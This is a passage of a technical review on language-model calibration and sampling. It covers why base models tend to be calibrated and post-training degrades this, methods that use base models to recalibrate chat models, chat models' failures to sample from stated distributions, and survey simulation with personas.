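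The first is a theorem that connects calibration to the training loss. Take all the questions on which a model gives its most common answer with probability *c*, and let *a* be the share of these questions on which that answer is right. Now adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every string that expresses the most common answer by *e*<sup>t</sup>, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The average logarithmic loss on these questions changes by

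$$\Delta(t) = \log\left(1 - c + c\,e^{t}\right) - a\,t.$$

The slope of this curve at *t* = 0 is *c* − *a*. If confidence is higher than accuracy, the slope is positive, and a small negative *t* lowers the loss. If confidence is lower than accuracy, the slope is negative, and a small positive *t* lowers the loss. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and since the curve is convex, no value of *t* lowers the loss. So a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

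Nakkiran and colleagues use the example of a model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each string that expresses the top answer by 0.64 and rescaling lowers the model's confidence to 60%. This reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats per question.

The second step is to assume that pre-training achieves such gains if the adjustment is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues don't prove this for real language models, though earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues proves something similar for simpler networks. The assumption is fairly modest, because a model can be far from the best possible predictor of text and still have no easy improvements left.

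The third step is to work out when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start lowering the probability of Paris at the first token, when the wording of the answer may still be undetermined. Suppose the model is 70% likely to answer Paris and 30% likely to answer Lyon. If the first token is "Paris", the answer is certain to be Paris, so the adjusted model multiplies that token's probability by 0.64 and leaves the probability of "Lyon" unchanged. If the first token "The" could still lead to either answer, with a 70% chance of Paris, its probability is multiplied by 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3, or about 0.75. The model then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

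To calculate these factors, the model needs to predict at each point how likely it is to end up answering Paris, but not whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these predictions, a small extra circuit could compute the adjusted token probabilities.

A base model should therefore be calibrated on questions for which it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. This means base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning may break this calibration, because they don't use the logarithmic loss. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, may break it too, because the model often can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

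### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (grade-school maths), OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions selected to be hard for OpenAI's models). The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Each prompt included five examples that showed the model whether to respond with a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, on the maths problems only, reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers drew 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, using a simple program for most of the maths responses and a language model for the rest. They ran over 650 tests, each with up to 10,000 questions.

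Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and it made little difference whether they used a phrase or a sentence. Even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Larger models were right more often, but their calibration was no better. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions.

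Many chat models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. A model's accuracy limits how much calibration error overconfidence can cause. If a model gives the same answer in all 50 samples on every question, its confidence is always 100%, so its calibration error equals its error rate. Such a model has a calibration error of only 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time, but 0.60 if it is right 40% of the time. A low calibration error on easy questions is therefore poor evidence that a chat model's samples still carry information about its uncertainty.

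Base models are consistently well calibrated, whereas Guo and colleagues found modern image classifiers badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues point to a difference in training practice. Developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care mainly about the number of mistakes, and often keep training after the held-out loss has started to rise.

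Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small adapter, a set of extra trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and kept the original weights fixed. They trained the adapter to read a GSM8K question and immediately produce the original model's answers, right or wrong, in the same proportions. They then measured the gap (a KL divergence) between the adapter's predictions and the original model's answers.

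Five models and three response styles gave 15 cases to compare. The original model was well calibrated where the gap was small. Both the gap and the calibration error were large in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. This fits the theory, and the test makes its prediction without using the correct answers. But all 15 cases come from one model family and one set of questions, and the contrast between direct answers and chain of thought accounts for much of the correlation. Something else about chain of thought could cause both the gap and the miscalibration.

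The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the most common answer in human writing is often wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had found their large base models well calibrated on the same questions, but they listed the possible answers in the prompt. Choosing among listed answers may depend less on how often people repeat each one.

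### Underconfidence after reasoning

When base models reasoned before answering, they became underconfident on both sets of maths problems. This may seem strange, since reasoning makes models more accurate.

This result comes from how the test defines confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model's reasoning reaches the right answer in 60% of samples on every question, and its mistakes are scattered over many wrong answers. The right answer is then the most common one on almost every question, so a vote among 50 samples is right nearly 100% of the time. But the winning answer gets only 60% of the votes, which the test counts as 60% confidence. A user who draws one sample still has only a 60% chance of getting the right answer.

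The model could lower its loss by giving more probability to its most common answer, but it would have to predict that answer before reasoning, which it can't do for a hard problem. The same base models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately, so the miscalibration comes from the reasoning, not the subject matter.

Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder ones. Neither base models nor chat models are reliably calibrated when they reason, so base models are better calibrated mainly when the models answer directly.

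### Which stage of post-training does the damage?

Because SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, it could in theory leave calibration intact. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the Mistral 7B base model with a version trained with SFT and another trained with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

Other studies found that SFT models already have sizeable calibration errors. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang et al., 2025) tested successive versions of a Llama 3.1 8B model on multiple-choice medical questions. The ECE was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) tested Olmo 2 7B on TriviaQA and found an ECE of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. A plot in the paper shows that the base model was better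 calibrated than all three.

In both cases the error after SFT was more than half of the final error. DPO increased it further, and RLVR added little. RLVR's small effect doesn't show that it is harmless, because it came last, when the models were already overconfident.

These studies measured confidence from token probabilities, while Nakkiran and colleagues counted sampled answers, so the two sets of SFT results are not directly comparable. SFT could still cause overconfidence by the same mechanism as in image classifiers. An SFT dataset is much smaller than the pre-training text, and a model trained on it for several passes can keep improving on those examples while its loss on new questions rises.

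### Results that favour chat models

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the chat versions of Qwen3 had lower ECEs than the base versions and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This held at every size they tested and for all three of their measures of confidence.

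Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested Qwen3 and found the base models much better calibrated. Tao and colleagues probably got a different result because of their method. They asked for brief reasoning before the answer, and base models lost their calibration under that condition in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests. Their token-based measure averaged over the whole response, including the reasoning, so it partly reflects how predictable the wording is. Their other two measures relied on the model's written statement of its uncertainty, and a base model may not follow an instruction to write one. Tao and colleagues excluded responses that didn't fit the required format.

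This study shows that a base model isn't necessarily the better source of confidence for someone who uses an ordinary assistant prompt and reads one response, but it doesn't show that a chat model's sampled answers are better calibrated.

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of the vision-language models LLaVA and Qwen-VL before and after fine-tuning on questions about pictures. Fine-tuning raised average confidence, which is not an error if the model is accurate enough. It also raised accuracy, and it improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed.

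### Correcting a chat model with a base model

Developers can correct a chat model's overconfidence by choosing a temperature that makes its confidence match its accuracy, but this requires questions with known answers. If base models are calibrated, their confidence might substitute for those answers.

Luo and colleagues call their version of this idea Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). It uses multiple-choice questions without known answers. The base and chat models both assign probabilities to the option letters, and the method looks for the single temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

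DACA fits the temperature only on questions where the two models choose the same answer, because fitting it on all the questions makes the chat model underconfident. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives A 40% while the chat model gives it 95%. No temperature can lower the chat model's probability for its top answer below 50%, so the closest match is an even split, which requires an infinite temperature. Every such question pushes the shared temperature up. The base model's 40% is also a poor guide to whether the chat model is right, because the chat model is usually more accurate.

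For the chat version of Gemma 3 12B, DACA reduced the average ECE across the 57 MMLU subjects from 0.237 to 0.086. Fitting a temperature to known answers reduced it to 0.097, though only a small number of questions were available for fitting in each subject. DACA can also use a base model other than the chat model's own. OpenAI has not released a base model for GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used ones from other developers. On the medical questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B, and to about 0.08 with Llama and Qwen models.

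DACA's assumption is only approximately true, because a base model that is calibrated over all questions need not be calibrated on those where the chat model agrees with it. Suppose the base model gives 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and is right on 70. If the chat model agrees with it on 80 of these, and 62 of those 80 answers are right, accuracy on the 80 is about 78%, but the base model's confidence is still 70%. DACA also needs questions with answer options. For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues had the models judge whether an answer was right and used the probability of "Yes" as the confidence.

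In a follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two models internally by converting the activations at each layer into probabilities for the answer options. When the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer, these probabilities were similar through most of the network, and the main difference was that the chat model ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, their probabilities diverged sharply at an intermediate layer.

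The follow-up's method, Dual-Align, also uses the questions on which the models disagree. On these, it gives less weight to matching the base model's final probabilities and more to matching how evenly the chosen answer's score is spread over the layers after the point where the models diverge. It again produces a single temperature. Dual-Align reduced the ECE of the chat version of Gemma 3 27B from 0.238 to 0.052, while DACA reduced it to 0.168. For Llama 3.1 8B, Dual-Align reduced the ECE from 0.108 to 0.029, while DACA reduced it to 0.078.

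### Scoring the chat model's response

Tan and colleagues developed BaseCal for open questions. In its simpler form, the chat model writes a response and the base model assigns a probability to each token in it. The average of these probabilities is the confidence. This requires running a second model on every response.

The form that uses less compute replaces most of the base model with a linear map. Training runs both models on the same responses and fits the map to convert the chat model's final internal activations into the base model's. After training, the chat model's activations go through the map and then through the base model's last layer, which produces the token probabilities. Neither form requires known answers or changes what the chat model writes.

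On TriviaQA, both forms worked well. The table compares them with the average token probability from the chat model itself.

| Chat model | ECE, own probabilities | ECE, base model reads the response | ECE, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

The correction also worked for larger models. For Qwen2.5 72B, the ECE fell from 0.209 to 0.044 when the base model read the responses. The linear map did about as well on question sets it was not trained on, while a temperature fitted to known answers did much worse when Tan and colleagues applied it to a new set.

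The success of the linear map suggests that post-training does not erase all the information about uncertainty. Training the map requires the base model, but once the map is fixed, any information it provides about a particular response must come from the chat model's activations.

The results were much weaker on two other sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and SQuAD. The chat models' own probabilities had ECEs of 0.44 to 0.60, and the base model lowered these only to between 0.21 and 0.32. One likely reason is that BaseCal averages over all the tokens in a response. If the response is "The capital of France is Paris", and the base model gives "Paris" 50% and each of the other five words 90%, the average is 83%, even though the word that answers the question got only 50%. Nakkiran and colleagues found a different measure, the share of samples, to be calibrated, so BaseCal's failure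 on these questions does not contradict their results.

BaseCal also needs the weights of the matching base model, or at least its last layer, so it can't be used with most commercial models. Tan and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice and short factual questions, not on long responses or complex reasoning. It gives one number per response, so a user learns how much to trust the chat model's answer but not which other answers the base model would have given.

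## How badly do chat models sample from a distribution they are given?

Most chat models always repeat the most likely answer when the prompt gives them a distribution to sample from. On a trivia question, always repeating the best guess is at worst overconfident. But if the prompt asks for A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it is an error, because some of the answers should be B.

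### GPT-4o on seven targets

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o seven target distributions and called it 200 times on each, at temperature 1.

| Target | Share of the most frequent answer | TV distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 100% | 0.00 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 5 with 70%, 4 with 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Three options with 50%, 30% and 20% | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 with 50%, 5 with 50%, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% | 0.50 |
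| Five options with 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 1 to 5 with 20% each | 94% | 0.74 |

GPT-4o matched only the target that put all the probability on one answer. When the target was split between 1 and 5, it correctly avoided 2, 3 and 4 but answered 1 every time. When Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities of A and B, GPT-4o went from always answering A to always answering B, so the probabilities in the prompt affected which answer it gave but not how often it gave that answer.

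Requests for a random choice had similar results. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls, and only 15 of the 100 integers appeared at all. When the prompt ruled out 42, it avoided that number but returned 37 in 52% of calls. When asked for an integer from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls, and when asked to flip a coin, it returned heads in 85%.

As a group, people also favour certain numbers, but their choices are much less concentrated than GPT-4o's. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites psychological surveys in which 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

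### Why a higher temperature does not help

OpenAI's interface gives the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the tokens' scores. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, A's score was 14.75 higher than B's. Without a target in the prompt, it was only 6.5 higher, so asking for B 30% of the time made B less likely.

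At temperature *T*, a gap of *g* gives odds of exp(*g*/*T*) for A against B. To get 70/30, these odds must equal 0.7/0.3, which gives

$$T = \frac{g}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} = \frac{g}{0.847}.$$

A gap of 14 requires a temperature of about 17, and the measured gap of 14.75 requires slightly more. OpenAI's maximum is 2, at which GPT-4o would answer B about once in 1,600 calls. For the target with equal probabilities for 1 and 5, the gap was 9.21, and no finite temperature can reduce it to zero.

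A temperature of 17 would be useless even if OpenAI allowed it, because raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between all tokens' scores, not just between A's and B's. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 irrelevant tokens, each scoring 50 points below A. At temperature 1 they have practically no chance of appearing. At temperature 17 each is about 5% as likely as A, so together they are over 2,000 times as likely as A, and the model would write gibberish.

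In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures of up to 10. The samples still differed significantly from the target distributions, and the models often failed to put their answers in the requested format.

Changing the temperature also can't correct a model that favours the wrong answer. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small chat model, that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. It would have been almost exactly right if it had collapsed onto tails, the likelier side.

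Arabi and colleagues also report excess TV, the measured TV distance minus the error expected of a perfect sampler in the same number of calls. On 100 targets from several families of distributions, larger models without special training did not have lower excess TV than the 1.5B model.

### Evidence that post-training is responsible

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions on five target distributions: an even spread over 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split and two uneven distributions over five options. The average TV distance from the target was 0.19 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for the chat version. It rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. When they repeated the test with a different random seed, the chat version again had the larger distance in every family.

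The base models also sampled poorly, and post-training made the problem worse. All three base models failed both uneven five-option targets, with distances of 0.30 to 0.37.

The one clear exception to the pattern was Llama's chat version on the 70/30 target, where its distance was only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model. But on the fair coin its distance was 0.41, which means it gave one side about 91% of the time. It may have done well at 70/30 only because its own bias happened to be close to the target.

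Mistral's developers describe this model's post-training as SFT without RLHF, so preference training isn't necessary for the effect. The released checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B show the error growing at every stage:

| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Average TV distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 |

SFT and DPO each added about 0.09, and RLVR added 0.03. Each stage started from the previous one, so these figures don't show how much DPO or RLVR would add alone. The pattern also varies with the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked the diversity of responses across Olmo 3's training stages on 15 tasks. Models trained to write long reasoning lost more diversity at SFT, while ordinary assistants lost more at DPO.

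Jang and colleagues tested whether any long period of further training would worsen a model's sampling, and found that it did not in Qwen2.5-Coder. Qwen's developers made this model by training the same base model on trillions of additional tokens, without teaching it to follow instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203 and far better than the chat model's 0.540.

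In another experiment, Jang and colleagues varied the amount of post-training directly. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's weights to get the update from post-training, then added different fractions of this update to the base model.

| Fraction of the update | OLMo 2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
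| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The error rose almost steadily with the size of the update, and extending the update beyond the released model raised it further. In the main comparison, the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the chat models saw none. This experiment corrects that flaw by giving every version the same prompt. Qwen's error rose by 0.26 here, compared with 0.34 in the main comparison, so about three quarters of the original difference came from the weights.

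Jang and colleagues compared matched base and chat models only at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their evidence that larger models collapse comes from chat models alone.

### Exact probabilities for random integers

Ansari tested more pairs of models, though none larger than 8 billion parameters, and calculated the answer probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. A model can write an integer with or without a leading space, so Ansari multiplied the probability of each spelling by the probability that the model stops there, then added the two products. Without the stopping probability, the probability of "1" would include cases in which the model goes on to write "17".

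In all 15 pairs, the chat model's answers were less evenly spread over the integers from 1 to 30 than the base model's. Gemma 3 4B's TV distance from an even spread rose from 0.135 for the base model to 0.966 for the chat model, which answered 17 almost every time. The maximum possible distance is 0.967. SmolLM2 1.7B had the smallest increase, from 0.145 to 0.260. Among the base models, OLMo 2 7B had the most even spread, with a distance of 0.063, but some of the small Qwen models were already at 0.4 to 0.5.

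Ansari forced each chat model's reply to begin with "Answer: " so that the base and chat versions of a model would produce a number at the same point. The base models' prompts still included two examples that the chat models' prompts did not. Decoding settings explain little of the concentration. Excluding the least likely tokens, a common sampling setting, typically moved the distribution by only about 0.035.

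Post-training does more than sharpen the base model's preferences. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 most often, with a probability of 18%. The chat version gave 15 with a probability of 99% and almost never gave 17. Sharpening alone, such as by lowering the temperature, would have kept 17 as the most likely answer.

The chat models also rarely produced round numbers. In the range from 1 to 100, base models gave multiples of 10 about 92% of the probability they would have under a uniform distribution, while a typical chat model gave them almost none. This may be because post-training makes models more likely to choose numbers that look random.

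Gu and colleagues found the same contrast in models built for reasoning. They turned off reasoning and measured the probability each model gave to each digit from 0 to 9 when asked to pick one at random. Qwen3 8B gave 66% to one digit and 31% to another, while its base model gave every digit between 5% and 14%. The distance from an even spread was 0.77 for Qwen3 8B and 0.12 for its base model. For Olmo 3 7B, it was 0.65 after post-training and 0.11 before.

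### Reasoning, position bias and a predictable guard

Reasoning before answering does not solve the problem. Gu and colleagues had four models (Qwen3 8B and 32B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro) reason before each draw. The targets were the digits 0 to 9, the continuous range from 0 to 1, and a normal distribution. Each test used 1,024 separate calls.

For each model and target, the researchers then calculated a p-value, which is the probability that a perfect sampler would miss the target by at least as much as the model did. The largest of the 12 p-values was about 2 × 10⁻⁴², which shows that the errors aren't due to chance. But with over a thousand draws, even a modest bias can produce a tiny p-value, so the p-values don't measure how large the errors are.

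The models' written reasoning usually described the target distribution correctly, but their final answers were biased. In one example, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning ended with the number 3, but the model answered 8. Turning reasoning off did not help. With it off, Qwen3 8B answered 42 every time it was asked for a random integer from 1 to 100.

Some biases come from the order of the options, not their meaning. Given the list "left, right, up, down, fire", the models favoured "up", the third item. When Gu and colleagues moved "up" and "down" to the front, the models favoured "left" and "right", which were now third and fourth.

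A predictable choice can be costly if someone else can exploit it. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to act as a security guard who inspects one of four servers, A to D, at each request. The prompt explained that an attacker would adapt to the guard's habits and that each server should have the same chance of inspection. An attacker who has observed the guard for long enough will attack the server that it inspects least often. If the guard inspects server *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the attack succeeds with probability

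$$1 - \min_i p_i.$$

A guard that chooses uniformly at random inspects each of the four servers 25% of the time, so an attacker succeeds 75% of the time, and no guard can do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of calls and B in 30%, and almost never inspected A or D, so an attacker could succeed 99.9% of the time. The rate was also 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash.

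### Separate calls and long lists

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions, from a weighted coin to ones with extreme outliers. They collected 1,000 values through separate calls and another 1,000 by asking for a single list. A model passed if a perfect sampler would produce values further from the target at least 1% of the time.

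When sampled in separate calls, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The other, Llama 4 Scout, passed one test, a coin that should come up 1 with probability 70%. On that coin, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about as far off as a model that always answers 1.

Models did somewhat better when asked for a list of samples. The median model passed 1 of the 15 tests, and the best, GPT-4o, passed 6. On the weighted coin, GPT-4o's list matched the target almost exactly, but its share of 1s across separate calls was off by 0.31.

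This is probably because a model writing a list can adjust each value to the ones before it, for example by adding 0s after too many 1s, whereas a separate call has no record of earlier answers. A list is therefore a poor test of random sampling, because its values can have the right proportions without being independent. Zhao and colleagues tested only the proportions. Gu and colleagues also checked the order and found that one list from Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its pattern every ten values. When they requested many lists, the first value was biased too.

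In tests with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, errors grew once the lists went beyond about 1,000 values. Zhao and colleagues report a smaller increase with the number of separate calls, but sample size is unlikely to be the cause. If every call uses the same prompt and settings, every answer comes from the same distribution, so the average error can't rise as the number of calls grows. Chance or a change in the service is a more likely cause.

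Zhao and colleagues also tested models on two practical tasks. In one, they asked six models to write medical multiple-choice questions, one per call, with the correct answers spread evenly over A to D. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at A in only 4.5% of the questions and at C in 54.6%, so a student who knew no medicine could get more than half of them right by always choosing C.

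The other task was to write descriptions of people for an image generator, with gender and ethnicity in US census proportions. GPT-4o described men 75% of the time when the target was 49.5%, and it described no Hispanic people when the target was 20%. Llama 4 Scout described women 97% of the time. The prompt also asked for seven coat colours in equal shares, and Llama 3.3 70B made 96% of the coats green.

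### Newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other chat models. The table shows which integer from 1 to 100 each model produced most often, and the model's TV distances on the targets used for the base and chat pairs.

| Model | Favourite integer and its share | Fair coin | 70/30 target | Average of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42, 78% | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
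| GPT-5.4 | 73, 11% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47, 100% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53, 89% | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42, 91% | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1, 33% | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

GPT-5.4 was clearly better than GPT-4o. It returned 59 different integers in 200 calls, where a perfect sampler would return about 87. Its average distance was 0.29, higher than the 0.19 to 0.20 of the much smaller base models, which had worked examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the integer 47 in all 200 calls. All five models could describe the same targets almost perfectly, so a misunderstanding of the prompts does not explain their poor sampling.

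Results for newer models also depend on the wording and language of the request. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 split its coin flips 54 to 46 when the prompt was in Chinese, but strongly favoured one side in French and Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave tails in Chinese, English and Spanish, but leaned towards heads in French.

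Asked for a random integer from −10 to 10, most of the models in that study came close to an even spread, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave the same number. Someone who needs random answers still can't assume that a model that passes one such test will pass another, even if only the prompt's language changes.

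## Can a model describe a distribution it cannot sample from?

Most chat models can describe distributions they fail to sample from. What this shows about a model's knowledge depends on the task. In some experiments the model only has to copy probabilities from the prompt, while in others it has to calculate the probabilities itself or know how people answer a survey.

### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for a single answer and two ways of asking it for the whole distribution. They used the same five targets as in their comparison of base and chat models.

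| Prompt | Average TV distance from the targets |
|---|---|
| One answer: plain request | 0.52 |
| One answer: reports how far the model's earlier answers were from the target | 0.47 |
| One answer: apologises for unclear instructions and restates the target | 0.48 |
| One answer: describes the earlier errors as those of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| One answer: names the bias and asks the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
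| One answer: gives 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| One answer: asks the model to reason silently in four steps | 0.43 |
| One answer: gives an algorithm for drawing at random | 0.48 |
| Whole distribution: a list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| Whole distribution: probabilities | 0.03 |

GPT-4o missed the target by more than 0.20 in 38 of the 40 combinations of eight single-answer prompts and five targets. Both kinds of description came within 0.05 of every target.

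The algorithm needs a random number, and it failed because GPT-4o had to supply that number itself. For the 70/30 target, the rule was to think of a number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.70. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly in every call, but its numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. On one of the five-option targets, however, only 20% of its answers matched the number it had written down.

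Jang and colleagues count a list as a description because GPT-4o did not draw the items independently. It wrote the 20 items in nearly the same order every time, and for the fair coin it alternated between heads and tails. When they asked for a one-item list, the errors were as large as they were for ordinary single answers.

GPT-4o may have made no error when it wrote probabilities. Jang and colleagues scored these responses by having a program draw 200 answers from the stated probabilities. With 200 draws for a fair coin, chance alone gives a distance of about 0.03.

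Llama 3.1 8B could already write accurate lists before post-training. The average distance was 0.08 for the base model, which was given one worked example, and 0.06 for the chat model. Post-training made this model much worse at sampling from these targets but no worse at describing them.

### The copying objection

In all these tests, the prompt contains the target, so a program that copied text from the prompt would describe it equally well. To test for knowledge, researchers need a distribution that is not in the prompt but that they can check. Opinion surveys are a convenient source because thousands of people have answered the same questions and the results are on record.

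To test whether a model knows a distribution, researchers need one that they can check but that isn't in the prompt. Opinion surveys are a convenient source because thousands of people have answered the same questions and the results are on record.

### Simulating a survey

Some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents, for example to test a questionnaire before paying people to answer it. The usual method, sometimes called silicon sampling, starts with personas, which are short descriptions of invented respondents, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman with a college degree. The model answers each question once as each persona, and the researchers pool the answers as if they came from real people.

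Jang and colleagues tested this method on 100 questions with five-point answer scales from OpinionQA, a benchmark that uses the Pew Research Center's American surveys. They gave GPT-4o 100 personas whose combinations of race, sex, age, education, income and party came from real Pew respondents. They also asked GPT-4o, in a single call without personas, what share of the population would choose each answer.

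The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the Pew results, and the single description had a distance of 0.22. Matching the Pew results would therefore require changing the responses of 46 in every 100 simulated people for the pooled answers and 22 in every 100 for the description.

Jang and colleagues measured how much GPT-4o's answers varied by pairing 20 questions with each of five personas and repeating each pairing 50 times. In 57% of the 100 pairings, the model gave the same answer every time, and in 80% it gave one answer in more than 90% of calls.

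People who share these six attributes often disagree, so repeating one answer for each persona can distort the survey estimate. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans agree with a statement, and the survey has equal numbers of each. Overall, 57.5% agree. If the model always gives the more common answer for each party, all the simulated respondents agree, and the estimate is 100%. The model could make this error even if it could state both percentages exactly.

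The personas could also have been the problem, since different surveys reached somewhat different people. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with personas matched to the people who had answered each question. The distance was 0.48, no better than before.

Describing seems to work even for questions the model doesn't know well. Jang and colleagues checked the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst. Although this selection works against the descriptions, their average distance was still lower than that of the pooled answers (0.34 versus 0.49). Across all 100 questions, the errors of the two methods were almost uncorrelated. If missing knowledge were the main cause of both errors, they should have tended to rise together.

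Describing also beat ordinary persona sampling on three smaller chat models. The distance fell from 0.44 to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.53 to 0.24 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.47 to 0.24 for Qwen3 8B. On Llama, however, sampling that varied the wording and the order of the options between calls reached 0.28, slightly better than describing.

The description gives probabilities for the whole population, while each sampled answer is about one person. The description's advantage could come from asking about the group, from asking for probabilities, or from both.

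### Three ways to express a group's opinions

The earlier *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked models to simulate the answers of a named group, such as Democrats. It kept the question about the group the same and changed only the form of the answer, obtaining a distribution in three ways: from the probabilities of the option letters, from a list of 30 answers, and from percentages that the model wrote out.

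They first tried a biased coin whose probability of heads was in the prompt. The token probabilities were far from the target, while the lists and written probabilities were much closer. This test has the same copying problem as the ones above, but their main benchmark did not supply the answer. It used three datasets:

- 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, with the answers of six American groups (Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people)
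- 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international surveys, chosen for large disagreements between countries
- ratings of 235 books, which Meister and colleagues collected by showing 346 people summaries and asking how likely they were to read each book

The researchers gathered the book ratings for this study, so a model could not have learned them from published survey results. The ratings also show whether a model can predict preferences that are less directly political.

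The table gives the average TV distance from the real groups' answers. Meister and colleagues did not report token probabilities for the two Anthropic models.

| Model | Written probabilities | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
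| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Written probabilities were the most accurate for every model. Giving every option the same probability, which requires no knowledge of the group, produced a distance of 0.363. The token probabilities were less accurate than this because they put nearly all the weight on one or two options. Temperature scaling reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.273, but Llama's only to 0.469.

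The comparison with an even spread matters because the researchers deliberately chose many questions on which people disagree, and on such questions any method that spreads its probabilities will beat one that doesn't. The written probabilities also beat the even spread by 0.07 to 0.14, so they contained some information about which answers were popular.

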